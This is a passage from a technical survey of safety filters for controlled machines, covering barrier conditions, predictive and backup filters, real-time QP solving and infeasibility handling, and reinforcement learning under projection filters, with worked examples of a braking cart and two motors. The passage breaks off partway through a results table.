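The filter then projects the proposal onto the actions that satisfy all rows. With γ = 1, the last term vanishes and the result is ordinary projection. A smaller γ keeps the state further from the boundary (*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). If the slack starts non-negative and the condition holds at every step, the slack stays non-negative.

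At p = 4 and v = 4, the row p + 1.5v ≤ 12.25 has a slack of 2.25. With γ = 0.5, at least half of that slack, 1.125, must remain after the next step, which requires a ≤ −1. No other row sets a stricter limit on a. The table compares the cart's motion under this rule with its motion under projection and under the governor with a target of 9.9, while the controller keeps proposing +2.

| Time (s) | Projection: position (m), action | Barrier, γ = 0.5: position, action | Governor: position, action |
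|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 0 | 4.00, −1.00 | 4.00, −1.10 |
| 0.5 | 6.00, −2 | 5.88, −1.50 | 5.86, −2.00 |
| 1.0 | 7.75, −2 | 7.44, −1.75 | 7.34, −1.73 |
| 1.5 | 9.00, −2 | 8.59, −1.88 | 8.35, −1.23 |
| 2.0 | 9.75, −2 | 9.30, −0.94 | 8.99, −0.79 |
| 2.5 | 10.00, 0 | 9.65, −0.47 | 9.38, −0.49 |

Under the barrier condition, the cart never needs to brake at full force, and its distance to the wall halves with each of the last steps. The spare braking force can help if a brake is weak, but only a robust set can guarantee that it is enough.

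#### When the rows conflict

The row-by-row condition can reject every action even when the cart is in no danger. At p = 4, for example, the position row alone has a slack of 6 m, and with γ = 0.25 it must keep 4.5 m of it. That requires a ≤ −4, which is twice the braking the cart can deliver.

A set of barrier rows is compatible if every state in the region has a permitted action that satisfies all the rows. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) formulates this as a condition to verify before the filter runs. With a linear model and linear rows, checking the polytope's vertices is enough, because blending the vertices' actions gives an action for any state between them. In other cases that argument can fail, and *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (2026) proposes certificates that extend compatibility from the vertices to their convex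 hull. The cart's polytope fails the check even with γ = 0.5, because at the vertex p = 7, v = 3.5, the row p + v ≤ 11 would require a ≤ −2.4. The filter found an action at every step of the run in the table, but it might not if the cart started nearer the boundary.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* avoids the conflict by using one barrier for the whole polytope, so only that barrier has to satisfy the rule. The barrier is one minus the largest fraction of any limit that the state uses. For a polytope with positive right-hand sides, this fraction is the largest Hᵢx/hᵢ. At p = 4 and v = 4, the cart uses 14/16.25, or 86%, of its most heavily used limit, so the barrier is 0.14. With γ = 0.5, the barrier must be at least 0.07 at the next state, which can therefore use at most 93% of the limit in every row.

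| γ | Row by row: a at most | One barrier for the whole set: a at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −0.86 |
| 0.25 | −4 (impossible) | −1.29 |
| Close to 0 | −16 (impossible) | −1.72 |

The single barrier always leaves at least one permitted action if the polytope is control invariant and contains the origin in its interior. The cart's state is 0.86 times some state on the polytope's boundary. From that boundary state, some permitted action would keep the cart in the polytope. From the cart's actual state, 0.86 times that action keeps it within 86% of its limits. This argument requires a linear model and a convex set of permitted actions containing zero.

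The same barrier condition can bring a machine back after something has pushed it out of the safe set. The barrier is negative outside the set, and the condition forces the violation to shrink at every step. An ordinary invariance check doesn't provide a way to recover from there. Recovery is guaranteed only within a larger set that the designer has computed with a robustness margin.

#### Continuous time and nonlinear machines

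Many barrier methods work in continuous time and require dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where h is now the barrier and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this condition is linear in the action, even if the rest of the model is complicated. The filter therefore remains a quadratic program for many robots and vehicles. In discrete time, this linearity is often lost. Schoellig and colleagues note that the filter is convex for a linear model with a concave barrier, but may otherwise be a small nonconvex program. They add that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

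A polytope's barrier function has corners, where it has no single rate of change. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) handles them by imposing the barrier condition on every row that is tied for the tightest at the current state. In continuous time, the other rows don't need the condition until they also become the tightest, because the state can't jump across them.

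Molnar (2025), in *Navigating Polytopes with Safety*, rounds off the corners instead. The smallest slack over all rows describes a polytope, and the largest of these values over several polytopes describes their union. Molnar replaces both operations with smooth formulas, so that even an L-shaped obstacle gives one inequality with a closed-form solution. The smoothing removes a little usable space where two walls meet, and a smoothing parameter of κ = 5 keeps a point ln 2/5 ≈ 0.14 m away from both. For unions, the smooth formula errs on the unsafe side, so the designer has to subtract a buffer. In Molnar's examples, the controller sets the velocity directly, so braking distance doesn't matter.

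### Spectral selection for sets with holes

A vehicle is clear of a polytope-shaped obstacle, such as the square pillar earlier, if it is on the outer side of at least one face. In discrete time, the barrier condition therefore allows any action in a union of half-spaces, which a quadratic program can handle only with switch variables that select a face.

Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026), in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, make the choice from the current state. Suppose the obstacle is the set of points with aᵢᵀx ≤ bᵢ for every i. The method has three steps:

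1. Compute aᵢᵀx − bᵢ for every face. It is positive if the vehicle is on the outer side.
2. Select the face with the largest value and call it i*.
3. Apply the barrier condition to that face alone and project the proposal onto the actions that satisfy it.

The condition is one linear inequality in the action:

aᵢ*ᵀx⁺ − bᵢ* ≥ (1 − γ)(aᵢ*ᵀx − bᵢ*)

Suppose the square pillar lies between −1 and 1 in both directions and a vehicle is at x = −3, y = 0.5. The vehicle is 2 m clear of the left face and on the inner side of the other three, so the filter selects the left face. With γ = 0.2, the next position must be at least 1.6 m clear of that face, which means x ≤ −2.6. This constraint does not restrict movement up, down or away from the pillar. As the vehicle passes the corner, the filter switches to another face.

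The guarantee still holds when the selected face changes. The condition keeps the vehicle outside the selected face, and therefore outside the obstacle, and choosing the best face at the next step can't reduce the clearance. After k steps the clearance is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its initial value, as long as an action that satisfies the condition exists at every step.

The method is called "spectral" because its more general form places the values for all faces on the diagonal of a matrix. These values are the matrix's eigenvalues, so selecting a face amounts to selecting an eigenvector. The same construction works for some curved obstacles and for free space made up of several convex cells, though the filter for cells is a semidefinite program, which takes more computation to solve. An earlier condition, from *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*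 (2025), restricts the whole matrix. In the pillar example, it would keep the next position within 0.4 m of the present one in both x and y, even if the vehicle is moving away. Close to the pillar, this box shrinks to almost nothing and can trap the vehicle. Paredes Salazar and colleagues prove that every action allowed by the earlier condition also satisfies the new one.

In a simulation with a pentagon and a curved obstacle, spectral selection and the older filter produced paths that differed by only centimetres on average, after the older filter's condition was loosened so that the vehicle could slide along an obstacle. Spectral selection took 1.9 ms per step on average and the older filter took 92 ms, partly because they used different solvers. The slowest step with spectral selection took 55 ms, but the simulated controller made a decision every 10 ms, so this implementation on a laptop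 was not yet fast enough to rely on.

A larger concern is that the method assumes a suitable action exists. The simulated filters put no limit on acceleration, and the barriers depend only on position. With γ = 0.2 and 10 ms steps, the filter does not intervene on a vehicle heading straight for a face at 2 m/s until it is 10 cm away. The vehicle then has to lose about a fifth of its speed per step, a deceleration of roughly 40 m/s², far more than most vehicles can manage. Paredes Salazar and colleagues also leave open whether one action can satisfy the conditions for several obstacles at once. Spectral selection reduces the computation the nonconvex filter needs, but a designer still has to account for braking distance, as the cart's polytope does.

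### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of using a precomputed safe set. At each step it does the following:

1. It searches for a plan of T actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. All predicted states must respect the limits, and the last must lie in a terminal set, a known control invariant set.
2. It sends the first action to the machine.
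3. It keeps the rest of the plan as a backup.

In the notation used for projection, the search reads

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖² subject to xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ, the limits at every step, and x_T in the terminal set

where u_des is the controller's proposal and x₀ the current state.

For the cart, the terminal set can be the states in which it stands still between −100 and 10. From 4 m/s, the cart cannot stop within three steps, so the filter finds no valid plan. With four steps, the only valid plan is to brake fully throughout, so the filter sends −2. With five steps, the cart can coast for one step before braking, so the filter sends 0, and adding more steps doesn't change this. Projection onto the full 14-sided polytope also gives 0, but the filter doesn't require computing the polytope.

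If the filter finds a plan once, a plan exists at every later step, because the rest of the old plan, followed by one action that keeps the system in the terminal set, is also valid. This guarantee requires an accurate model, or limits tightened by a tube. If the solver fails, the machine can follow the stored plan.

The designer can shorten the plan by enlarging the terminal set. If the terminal set also contains the states from which the cart can stop within three steps, a two-step plan is enough to permit coasting. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) let the terminal set grow during operation. Their filter predicts the paths the system would follow under a fixed backup controller. It verifies that the controller would return the system to the original set from balls of states along these paths, then stores those balls. In a simulated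 quadrotor task, this allowed a shorter prediction horizon than the standard method's.

#### Simulating a fallback instead of optimising

If the machine has a good fallback, the filter can simulate it and skip the search. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods of this kind:

- Model predictive shielding simulates one step of the controller followed by the fallback. If the path stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise the fallback takes over.
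- Gatekeeper simulates the controller for several steps before the switch and looks for the latest switching time that is still safe.
- Backup control barrier functions use the simulated fallback path to build barrier conditions, then send the closest action that satisfies them.

All three work with nonlinear models. How much freedom they leave the controller depends on the fallback. With full braking as the fallback, shielding recovers the cart's whole safe set. If the fallback brakes at only 1 m/s², the cart needs 8 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the filter intervenes much earlier.

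Kim and colleagues show that these filters are also cautious because they judge a proposal by whether the fallback could keep the machine safe, not by whether the controller's own plan is safe. Suppose a car intends to steer round a pillar, and its fallback can only brake in a straight line. Shielding will stop the car in front of the pillar. Gatekeeper may let the car continue, because it also tests the path that passes the pillar first and brakes afterwards. They prove that gatekeeper accepts the controller's action in every state where shielding does, and possibly in more. But gatekeeper has to predict the controller's actions several steps ahead, which is possible for a neural network whose inputs the filter can simulate but hardly possible for a human driver.

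### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on what the designer already has. A machine with a well-tested emergency stop needs little more to replace unsafe actions, and one with a good autopilot suits a governor. Projection is a very good choice for a small linear system with a computed polytope. A barrier condition on the same polytope makes interventions smoother but adds one parameter. For a larger linear system, planning online can be easier than computing the polytope. Designers also combine the methods. For example, they can base a barrier on the set of states from which a predictive filter finds a plan.

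The last column of the table leaves out the model, the error bounds and the state estimate, which every method has to trust.

| Method | Offline work | Online work | Conservatism | Nonlinear models | What else must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a fallback | A fallback and a set in which it is safe | One check, or one simulation | Discards the whole proposal; room depends on the fallback | Suitable if the filter can simulate or bound the motion | The fallback |
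| Projection | A control invariant polytope | One QP | Smallest change to each action, but late and abrupt | Needs a verified inner polytope and bounds on the motion; otherwise often nonconvex | The polytope and the solver |
| Radial scaling | The same polytope | A linear program, often plus a search for the centre | Also changes safe actions | Needs a convex safe action set | The polytope, the centre and the solver |
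| Reference governor | A stabilising controller and its admissible set | A small QP over the target | Excludes states that only other controllers could save | Needs specialised versions | The controller behaving as designed |
| Barrier condition | A barrier function, or a polytope to build one from | Usually one QP | Adjustable; earlier and gentler | A QP in continuous time if the action enters linearly; barriers are hard to find | That some action satisfies all rows |
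| Predictive safety filter | A small terminal set | Optimisation over the whole plan | Low with a long plan, high with a short one | Nonconvex optimisation | The terminal set, and the solver or the stored plan |

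## Solving the check in time and handling the case with no solution

Checking an action takes one multiplication of a matrix by a vector. With 200 inequalities in 12 variables, that means 2,400 multiplications, or about 14 µs on a small 168 MHz processor that does one per clock cycle. Correcting an action takes more work because the filter must solve a quadratic program (QP) to determine which of the 200 limits restrict the correction. The machine keeps moving while the solver runs, and the solver may finish late, return a slightly wrong solution or find that none exists.

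### Active limits and multipliers

With a single action, as for the cart, every row is an upper or lower bound, and the filter only has to apply the strictest ones. The problem is harder with two actions. Suppose two actuators share the limit u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and the controller proposes (1, 1). The formula for one violated row subtracts 0.5 from each action and gives (0.5, 0.5).

If we add the limit u₁ ≤ 0.2, the closest allowed action to the proposal is (0.2, 0.8). Correcting the previous result for this limit gives (0.2, 0.5), which is allowed but farther from the proposal than necessary. Applying the corrections in the opposite order gives (0.1, 0.9), which is also not the closest. A later correction can also violate a limit that an earlier one enforced. If the added limit is u₂ ≥ 0.8 instead, correcting for the shared limit first and then for the new one gives (0.5, 0.8), which exceeds the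 shared limit by 0.3.

A limit is active if the solution lies exactly on its boundary. At (0.2, 0.8), both original limits are active. Each has a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the limit pushes the action away from the proposal:

(0.2, 0.8) = (1, 1) − λ₁(1, 1) − λ₂(1, 0), with λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.6

An allowed action is the closest one if the active limits' multipliers account for the whole correction in this way and none is negative. A negative multiplier means a limit is pulling the action towards its boundary, which should never happen. For the proposal (1, 0.1), treating both limits as active would again give (0.2, 0.8), but the shared limit's multiplier would be λ₁ = −0.7. The shared limit is therefore not active, and the closest action is (0.2, 0.1).

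If we knew which limits were active, the filter would only have to solve a few linear equations. But 200 limits have 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive limits, so a solver needs a better method than trying them all.

### Solver families

*OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2017) describes three families of QP solvers, including active-set solvers. An active-set solver starts with a guess of which limits are active and solves the resulting equations. It then adds a limit to the guess if the answer breaks it, or drops one if its multiplier is negative. The active limits often change little between control steps, so the previous guess is a good starting point. qpOASES is an open-source solver of this type. In the worst case, the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of limits, though this is uncommon in practice.

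Interior-point solvers replace the limits with a penalty that rises steeply near each boundary, then weaken it in stages so that the solution can approach the boundary. They usually need few iterations, but each one takes a lot of computation, and starting from the previous solution helps little.

Operator-splitting solvers such as OSQP alternate between two easy problems. They solve a set of linear equations without enforcing the limits, then move each row's value back into its permitted range. They use the mismatch between the two results to adjust the next round. The matrix in the equations stays almost the same, so the solver can do the slowest computation once and reuse the result. These solvers reach moderate accuracy quickly. OSQP can then improve its approximate answer by using it to guess which limits are active and solving one more set of equations.

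All three families need a finite list of rows, but some filters built on a simulated fallback have one limit for every instant of the simulated path. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies when a finite selection of these limits still keeps the system safe.

Which solver family is fastest depends on the problem. Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, compared two solvers on a 29 g drone with a 168 MHz processor. The drone's predictive controller planned 15 steps ahead, 500 times a second, with limits on the four motor commands. Two sampling methods each produced about 1.2 million test problems, and the active-set solver DAQP was faster than the operator-splitting solver TinyMPC on all of them. Neither solver could start from a previous solution, so the test doesn't show how they would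 compare if they could.

#### One shared limit

Many filters have only one limit that couples the actuators, plus a minimum and a maximum for each actuator. For these, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, replace the general solver with a search over the shared limit's multiplier λ. For any given λ, the filter can compute each action separately:

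uᵢ = u₀ᵢ − λaᵢ/wᵢ, cut off at the actuator's minimum and maximum

Here u₀ᵢ is the proposed action, aᵢ is its coefficient in the shared limit, and wᵢ is the weight on changing it. In the example above, all coefficients and weights are 1. At λ = 0 the actions are (0.2, 1). As λ rises, the first actuator stays at 0.2 and the second falls, until their sum reaches 1 at λ = 0.2. The result is (0.2, 0.8), as before.

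With n actuators, the search passes at most 2n values of λ at which an actuator reaches or leaves one of its limits. For 32 actuators, it took about 0.05 ms in MATLAB, compared with about 0.5 ms for two general solvers. One of these, an interior-point solver, failed on seven of 1,920 solvable problems, all of them cases in which the actuators could only just satisfy the shared limit. A safety filter is most likely to encounter such problems when the machine is close to danger.

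### Storing the solutions in advance

The solution of a QP follows a simple pattern. As long as the same limits are active, it is a linear function of the problem's data plus a constant. The example has four such cases, here for a proposal (y₁, y₂):

| Proposal | Active limits | Action sent |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ ≤ 0.2 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 | none | (y₁, y₂) |
| y₁ + y₂ > 1 and y₁ − y₂ ≤ −0.6 | shared limit | (y₁ − e, y₂ − e), where e = (y₁ + y₂ − 1)/2 |
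| y₁ > 0.2 and y₂ ≤ 0.8 | limit on u₁ | (0.2, y₂) |
| y₂ > 0.8 and y₁ − y₂ > −0.6 | both | (0.2, 0.8) |

A designer can compute the regions and formulas before the machine runs. The filter then finds the region that contains the current data and applies its formula. Bemporad and co-workers developed this approach for predictive control in 2002 and called it explicit model predictive control.

Using a stored solution works well for small, fast systems. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* applies this method to an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 µs. The stored solution has 127 regions, and evaluating it takes at most 28.04 µs on the test hardware, even if the program has to search every region.

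The number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so storing them can soon exhaust the memory. For a chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the same paper solves a 55-variable QP online in 3.4 ms on average. This is fast enough for the chain's 100 ms steps but far too slow for the motor. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) reduce computation by reusing the current region's formula until the system enters another region.

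Another option is to train a neural network to approximate the filter's barrier function. In a steering example, the motor paper's approximation took 5.47 ms per step, against 5.95 ms for the exact filter. That speedup is too small to justify giving up the exact guarantee, though it is larger on hardware that evaluates many candidate actions in parallel.

### Guaranteeing an answer before the deadline

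Average solve times are weak evidence of safety, because a single late answer can cause a crash. Most solvers let the user cap the number of iterations, but the cap guarantees only that the solver stops, not that its answer is usable. In *EIQP*, Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) therefore require a timing certificate to guarantee that, before the deadline, the solver will either reach a set accuracy or report that the problem has no solution.

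*A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) shows how to compute the exact worst-case number of iterations for active-set solvers. With a linear model and fixed limits, successive problems differ only in a few numbers, such as the current state and the target. The algorithm divides the possible values of these numbers into regions in which the solver makes the same sequence of guesses, and the longest sequence is the worst case. For a model of an F-16 aircraft, one type of active-set solver needed up to 24 iterations. Random testing for about nine minutes, the same time the algorithm took, found no case that needed more than 15.

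*Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) converts iterations into time by running a finite set of representative problems on the machine's own processor and recording the longest time. Wikner and colleagues used this method on their drone, whose solver had to answer within 2 ms. Over a wide box of possible states, the solver sometimes missed the deadline, and an equally large random sample of problems didn't reveal the worst case. Over a smaller region based on recorded flights, the longest time was 1.375 ms.

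That result covers only the smaller region, and a gust or a collision could push the drone out of it. Wikner and colleagues also relaxed some of the method's formal assumptions, because the drone's operating system runs other tasks on the same processor. When they tuned the controller to use the motors more aggressively, it missed deadlines during a descent and the drone dropped below its target height.

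EIQP, the solver of Wu and colleagues, takes a different approach and always performs the same number of iterations:

N = log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)), rounded up

Here n is the number of variables and limits combined, and ε is the required accuracy. For ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives 178 iterations when n = 20 and 387 when n = 80, whatever the state or the proposal. Ordinary interior-point solvers usually need fewer than 50, but this isn't guaranteed. In an adaptive cruise control example with two variables, EIQP took less than 0.075 ms on a desktop computer. For problems whose only limits are a minimum and a maximum for each variable, *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a certified method that is five times faster than an earlier one.

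A solver's running time depends on the compiled program and the processor as well as the number of iterations. Even if that number is fixed, the designer has to measure or analyse the solver on the hardware that will run it.

### Answers slightly outside the polytope

Solvers stop when their answer is close enough, so the action may break a limit slightly. By default, OSQP accepts an error of 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest row value. For the two motors that share a 3 kW battery, with every row in kilowatts, that comes to 4 W, which is probably harmless. But the largest value sets the tolerance for every row, so if the designer writes the battery row in watts and the motor rows in kilowatts, the tolerance becomes about 3, which is 3 kW in the motor rows. Putting all rows on a similar scale avoids this.

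Small solver errors can also leave the next QP without a solution. At p = 6 and v = 4, the cart has to brake at exactly 2 m/s². If the solver returns −1.999, the cart will pass the wall by less than a millimetre, but its next state will be just outside the safe set. No action can return it to the set before the wall, so the next QP has no solution.

One remedy is to subtract the tolerance from the limits and treat the solver's error as part of the disturbance set W when computing the safe set. Every state in the set then has an action that leaves room for the error. The solver's error must stay within the tolerance on every problem the filter may have to solve. In an F-16 example, Wu and colleagues set EIQP's accuracy to 10⁻⁸ and found no violations when the controller planned ten steps ahead. At 25 steps, the average violation was 0.01 because the equations had become much more sensitive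 to small errors.

The filter can also recheck the answer, which takes no more computation than a membership test. If the answer fails, the filter can blend it with an action known to be well inside the polytope. For example, if the answer exceeds one limit by 0.001 and the known action is 1 below that limit, a blend with 0.1% of the known action satisfies the limit, because the limit is linear.

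Rounding can affect the recheck too, since a computer may round a tiny violation to zero. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore compute a range that is certain to contain the exact result. Their check has three outcomes: the action satisfies the limits, no action can satisfy them, or the arithmetic is too imprecise to tell. In the third case, the filter can try the action that satisfies the shared limit by the widest margin, even if that action is far from the proposed one.

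### When no action satisfies every limit

A QP is infeasible if its limits leave no permitted action. The cause is often a design fault, such as a safety limit that requires more than the actuators can deliver. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programs to check before operation that the QP is feasible throughout a chosen region of states. A QP can also become infeasible during operation if a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound, a sensor gives a wrong reading or the machine starts outside its safe set.

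A solver can prove infeasibility by combining the limits into a contradiction. In the earlier example, the battery limit is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3 and the slope limit is −u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so no action can satisfy both. In general, the solver looks for non-negative weights to multiply the inequalities by, so that adding them cancels all the variables and leaves a negative number on the right.

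Solvers don't always detect that a problem has no solution. Stellato and colleagues say OSQP can reliably detect infeasible problems. But when Wu and colleagues made random problems infeasible by adding contradictory limits, OSQP failed to detect some of these cases, even with a stricter tolerance and up to 500,000 iterations. MATLAB's quadprog performed poorly, and EIQP detected every case. A filter therefore shouldn't treat an answer as valid just because the solver reported no error.

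The default output after a failure can also be unsafe. MathWorks documents that its constraint enforcement block returns a possibly suboptimal action when it reaches its iteration limit (200 by default) and outputs zero for some infeasible problems. Zero may be safe for a robot arm that moves at a commanded speed, but it would let the cart coast into the wall.

#### Keeping a backup ready

A filter can prepare for both late answers and missing ones by computing its backup before it starts the solver:

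1. Compute the fallback action for the current state.
2. Check the proposal, and send it if it passes.
3. Otherwise, run the solver until a fixed time before the deadline.
4. Recheck the solver's answer, and send it if it passes.
5. If there is no valid answer, send the next action of the last verified plan, or the fallback action if there is no such plan.

A predictive safety filter's stored plan is enough if only the solver has failed. If an unexpectedly large disturbance has made the problem infeasible, the cart has left the planned trajectory, so a fallback that reacts to the measured state is better.

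#### Slack variables and their price

A slack variable keeps the problem solvable when limits conflict, which is why Arnström and Axehill soften the state limits in their motor and aircraft examples. The penalty on the slack determines whether the filter also breaks limits that it could have kept. Suppose the designer softens the shared limit in the two-actuator example to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 + s, with s ≥ 0, and keeps u₁ ≤ 0.2 hard. The solver minimises half the squared distance to the proposal (1, 1) plus a penalty on s:

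| Penalty | Action | Limit exceeded by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| 0.3s | (0.2, 0.8) | 0 |
| 5s² | (0.2, 0.818) | 0.018 |
| 50s² | (0.2, 0.802) | 0.002 |

To match the hard limit, a linear penalty must have a weight greater than the multiplier, which is 0.2 here. Engineers call such a penalty exact. A purely quadratic penalty always leaves some violation, because it barely penalizes very small ones.

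However, the multiplier depends on the proposal. If the controller proposes (1, 10), the multiplier rises to 5, and a linear penalty with a weight of 1 would allow the action (0, 9), which exceeds the limit by 8. A faulty controller could therefore override the limit by making extreme proposals. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a weight above the largest multiplier that any permitted state and proposal can produce.

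Ranking the limits avoids having to choose weights. The filter first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important limit. It then holds the violation at that level, does the same for the next limit, and only after the last limit looks for the action closest to the proposal. If the battery ranks above the demand for power on the slope, the motors receive 3 kW, which is 0.5 kW short of the demand. Each rank adds another problem to solve before the deadline.

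#### When softening makes sense

Softening is reasonable for comfort limits and safety margins. The cart's robust set requires p + 2v ≤ 13, while the nominal set allows up to 14. A slack variable with a maximum of 1 lets the cart use this margin without leaving the nominal set. While the cart is using the margin, it is protected only against disturbances smaller than those the robust set is designed to handle.

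Softening constraints can also reduce the damage when a violation is unavoidable. At p = 8 and v = 4, the cart can no longer avoid the wall. If the wall rows are softened with a high penalty and the brake limits stay hard, the solver chooses full braking, which reduces the speed of the impact. Wu and colleagues prefer to detect infeasibility and switch to a backup controller, because guarantees are difficult to prove for a softened problem. For the cart, both approaches lead to full braking.

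Softening defeats the purpose of a hard limit if the filter can violate the limit to make a smaller correction while a safe action still exists. It is particularly misleading in the rows of a control invariant set, where a violation has no immediate effect. At p = 6 and v = 4, for example, a low penalty on the slack variables might let the cart coast until it can no longer stop in time. A filter with slack variables should therefore report every use of them, and the designer should treat any use in these rows as a loss of the guarantee.

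## Training a learning agent under the limits

A reinforcement learning agent learns from what follows each action it proposes, so a filter that changes those actions also changes what the agent learns. Where the filter is placed during training affects how good the finished policy is, how long training takes, and whether the policy can later work without the filter.

Most of the algorithms below are actor-critic methods, which train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy and proposes an action in each state. The critic estimates the return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Training repeatedly adjusts the actor along the gradient, the direction that raises the estimated return. A filter can distort or erase this gradient.

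### Where to put the filter

The simplest option is to train without a filter and add one at deployment. The agent will break limits while it learns, so this is only acceptable in simulation. The policy may also learn to rely on actions that the filter later forbids. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning from Analytic Gradients*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) warn that such a policy can become suboptimal or even fail, because it has never learned a safe alternative. For example, a simulated driver that always passes slow cars by swerving through a forbidden lane may get stuck behind them once the filter blocks that move.

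A second option is to treat the filter as part of the environment. If the cart's agent proposes +2 and the filter sends 0, the agent records +2 as its action, along with the result it observes. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because the filter's corrections are treated as part of the machine's response to each command.

The filter can also be the last layer of the policy network. The algorithm then differentiates through the projection, computing how the corrected action would change if the proposed action changed. A designer can instead build a policy that can only output safe actions, so no correction is needed.

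If the safe set is right, the last three options all prevent violations during training as well as afterwards.

### Action aliasing

Projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. For the two motors that share a 3 kW battery, the proposals (2, 2), (1.8, 1.8) and (1.6, 1.6) all become (1.5, 1.5). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Suppose the best action is (1, 1), well within the limits, and the policy currently proposes (1.8, 1.8). It should lower both powers, but a slightly lower proposal, such as (1.7, 1.7), leads to the same action, next state and reward, so the agent gets no sign that it is moving in the right direction.

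When the filter is part of the environment, the problem appears in the critic. A perfect critic would give every proposal between (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) the same value, so its slope along that line would be zero. A critic network fitted to samples, however, tends to smooth the corner where the flat stretch meets the slope inside the polytope, and this error can leave a small gradient that still points in the right direction.

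With the filter in the policy, the critic only evaluates safe actions, and its gradient at (1.5, 1.5) correctly points towards less power. But the algorithm has to pass this gradient back through the projection by multiplying it by the projection's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the corrected action with respect to the proposal. On the battery's boundary, the Jacobian has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5):

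| What the critic's gradient asks for | Before the projection layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Less power in both motors | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Power shifted from motor 1 to motor 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The policy can therefore learn to divide the 3 kW differently but not to use less than 3 kW. Walter and colleagues prove that with d action components, the Jacobian for an unsafe proposal has rank at most d − 1, so the gradient is lost in at least one direction. At a corner of the polytope, where several limits are active, it is lost in more directions. The cart has only one action, so a single active limit removes the whole gradient.

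Aliasing does less harm when the best safe action lies on the boundary, for example when the task requires as much motor power as the limits allow. The gradient along the boundary can still lead the policy to that action. But the policy may get stuck at a corner, as it did in an illustrative navigation example from Markgraf and colleagues.

Some algorithms learn the same way whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. A2C, for example, learns the value of each state instead of each action. It makes a proposal more likely if the outcome was better than expected, without differentiating through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements then give identical updates throughout training. Aliasing still affects what A2C learns, because A2C can't use rewards to distinguish between proposals that the filter corrects to the same action.

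### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w‖u₀ − u‖²

where u₀ is the proposal, u is the corrected action and w is a weight. At p = 4 and v = 4, the cart's proposals +2 and +1 both become 0, but the first costs 4w and the second costs w. The agent can now tell that +1 is closer to being acceptable.

This doesn't help if the filter is a layer in the policy, because the gradient of the reward still has to pass through the same deficient Jacobian. One alternative is to add the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. This pulls unsafe proposals towards the boundary but no further, because the distance is zero once they reach it. The penalty also doesn't account for later corrections. If the cart coasts at p = 4, the filter makes no correction, but half a second later it will correct anything except full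 braking.

Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties. This critic evaluates the proposed action instead of the corrected one, so its gradient does not pass through the projection. It can also steer the policy away from the boundary if actions there tend to lead to corrections later.

Penalties change the agent's goal, so their weight matters. In a pendulum task where the filter almost never intervened, the environment version scored an average return of −11.5 without a penalty and −45.5 with w = 2. On a simulated quadrotor, the same weight reduced the number of corrections per test episode from 194 to 46 and improved the return from −49.4 to −42.8. Walter and colleagues note that too large a weight can make the gradient vanish for unsafe actions. This may happen when a tanh function limits the network's output, because tanh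 is almost flat at extreme values.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared both placements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows mean returns (higher is better) for TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state. Each mean covers seven training runs, each tested on ten random seeds, and the versions with a remedy use the best of four weights. The last column gives the training time of the two improved in-policy versions as a multiple of the plain environment version's.

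| Task | In environment, plain | In environment, penalty | In policy, plain | In policy, distance term | In policy, penalty critic | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–5.6 |
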